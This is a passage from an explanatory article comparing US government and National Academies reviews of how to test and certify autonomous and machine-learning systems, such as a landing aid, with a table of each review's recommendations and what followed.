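- Engineers can trace a misplaced corner to particular training images or to conditions outside the domain.
- The network recognises that it has never learned about a snow-covered runway.
- It stays accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as sensor noise.

The first of these would be especially valuable, because the aid could hand over to the pilot whenever its uncertainty was high. But the limits of testing still apply. To show that the network is wrong on fewer than one in a billion of the pictures it marks as certain, a developer would need about 3 billion independent pictures of that kind without an error. The committee acknowledges a related problem with the third quality. A detector of unfamiliar conditions works only if the training data vary in all the important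 ways, which nobody can fully check before the system enters service.

For that reason, the National Academies recommend a continuing cycle in which a system detects something new, then engineers collect data on it and retrain the network. The aid would eventually learn about snow this way, but the developer would have to repeat much of the testing after each retraining.

The committee attributes part of the gap to culture. Machine-learning researchers usually measure a component by itself, often by its average score, while safety engineers start with the whole system and ask how it could fail. The committee wants a new engineering discipline that combines the two, supported by university courses and shared test data. It also calls for an independent body to analyse incidents, including near misses, and for compulsory upgrades to remove their known causes.

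It is too early to judge the response, but AI has already advanced beyond some of what the committee described at the end of 2024. The committee noted that language models could help translate ordinary requirements into formal ones. By October 2026 such models were also writing large proofs about conventional software. The committee also judged that the largest models fell short of safety standards, partly because nobody could trace their answers to their training data. Models have since become far more capable, but greater capability does not make their answers traceable.

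### More autonomy or more proof

The table sets out the main advice of each review and what followed:

| Year | Review and sponsor | Main recommendation | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Defense Science Board, for the Pentagon | Replace levels of autonomy with a framework for sharing tasks; develop new tests | Framework apparently not adopted; some research on testing |
| 2014 | National Research Council, for NASA | Eight research projects | Partial progress; no known audit |
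| 2016 | Defense Science Board, for the Pentagon | Build justified trust; test learning systems throughout their lives | Test manual in 2024; test office cut by about half in 2025 |
| 2018 | Defense Science Board, for the Pentagon | Independent verification of machine learning | Some research; no sign of the shared data store |
| 2019 | Defense Innovation Board, for the Pentagon | Five ethical principles | Adopted in 2020; 29 of 64 later efforts incomplete in April 2026 |
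| 2022 | National Academies, for the Air Force Research Laboratory | Research on human–AI teams | No known audit |
| 2023 | National Academies, for the Air Force | A senior leader for AI testing | No known audit |
| 2025 | National Academies, for Open Philanthropy | A new engineering discipline and research agenda | Too early to judge |

The reviewers disagreed most clearly about timing. The Defense Science Board wanted more autonomy soon and treated lack of trust as an obstacle to remove. The 2014 and 2025 committees wanted better evidence first and considered lack of trust reasonable without it.

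The reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they covered different technology. The functions that the board called underused in 2012, such as automatic landing and return to base, follow rules that engineers can write down and test. The 2014 committee worried most about systems that adapt. A military could sensibly adopt the rule-based functions at once and wait for evidence about the adaptive systems. By 2016 the board was also considering systems that learn, and its advice on testing had moved much closer to that of the civil committees.

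The remaining difference is what happens without the new system. A robot that inspects a roadside bomb replaces a soldier who would otherwise have to approach it, so it can save lives even if it often fails. Passenger jets already have a fatality risk of about one in nine million flights, so a new landing aid could reduce safety far more than it could improve it. The military argument is weaker for weapons that choose targets, because errors also endanger civilians, who gain nothing from faster adoption.

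The sponsors' questions also influenced the advice. The Pentagon asked how to use autonomy more and received a list of obstacles to its use. NASA, which carries out research, received a research agenda, and a laboratory that studies human performance received one about people. This influence does not make the findings wrong, and the Defense Science Board criticised the department it advises quite freely. But the reviews' exclusions left gaps. The 2025 committee, for example, set aside the human role, although its equivalent of a landing aid would depend on a pilot or driver whenever the network reported high uncertainty.

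The reviews agree on more than one would expect given their sponsors' interests. Those that examined testing in detail concluded that testing once, before approval, is not enough for systems that change or meet new conditions. Several recommended that designers plan the human role from the start. The 2025 committee asked for independent analysis of incidents, much as the 2007 study of dependable software called for better failure reports.

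Adoption has depended more on how easy the advice was to carry out than on how important it was. The defense secretary needed only to sign off on five principles, and did so within four months. Testing a weapon throughout its life takes specialists, data and money every year, and the Pentagon has cut the independent office that the board expected to develop the testing methods.
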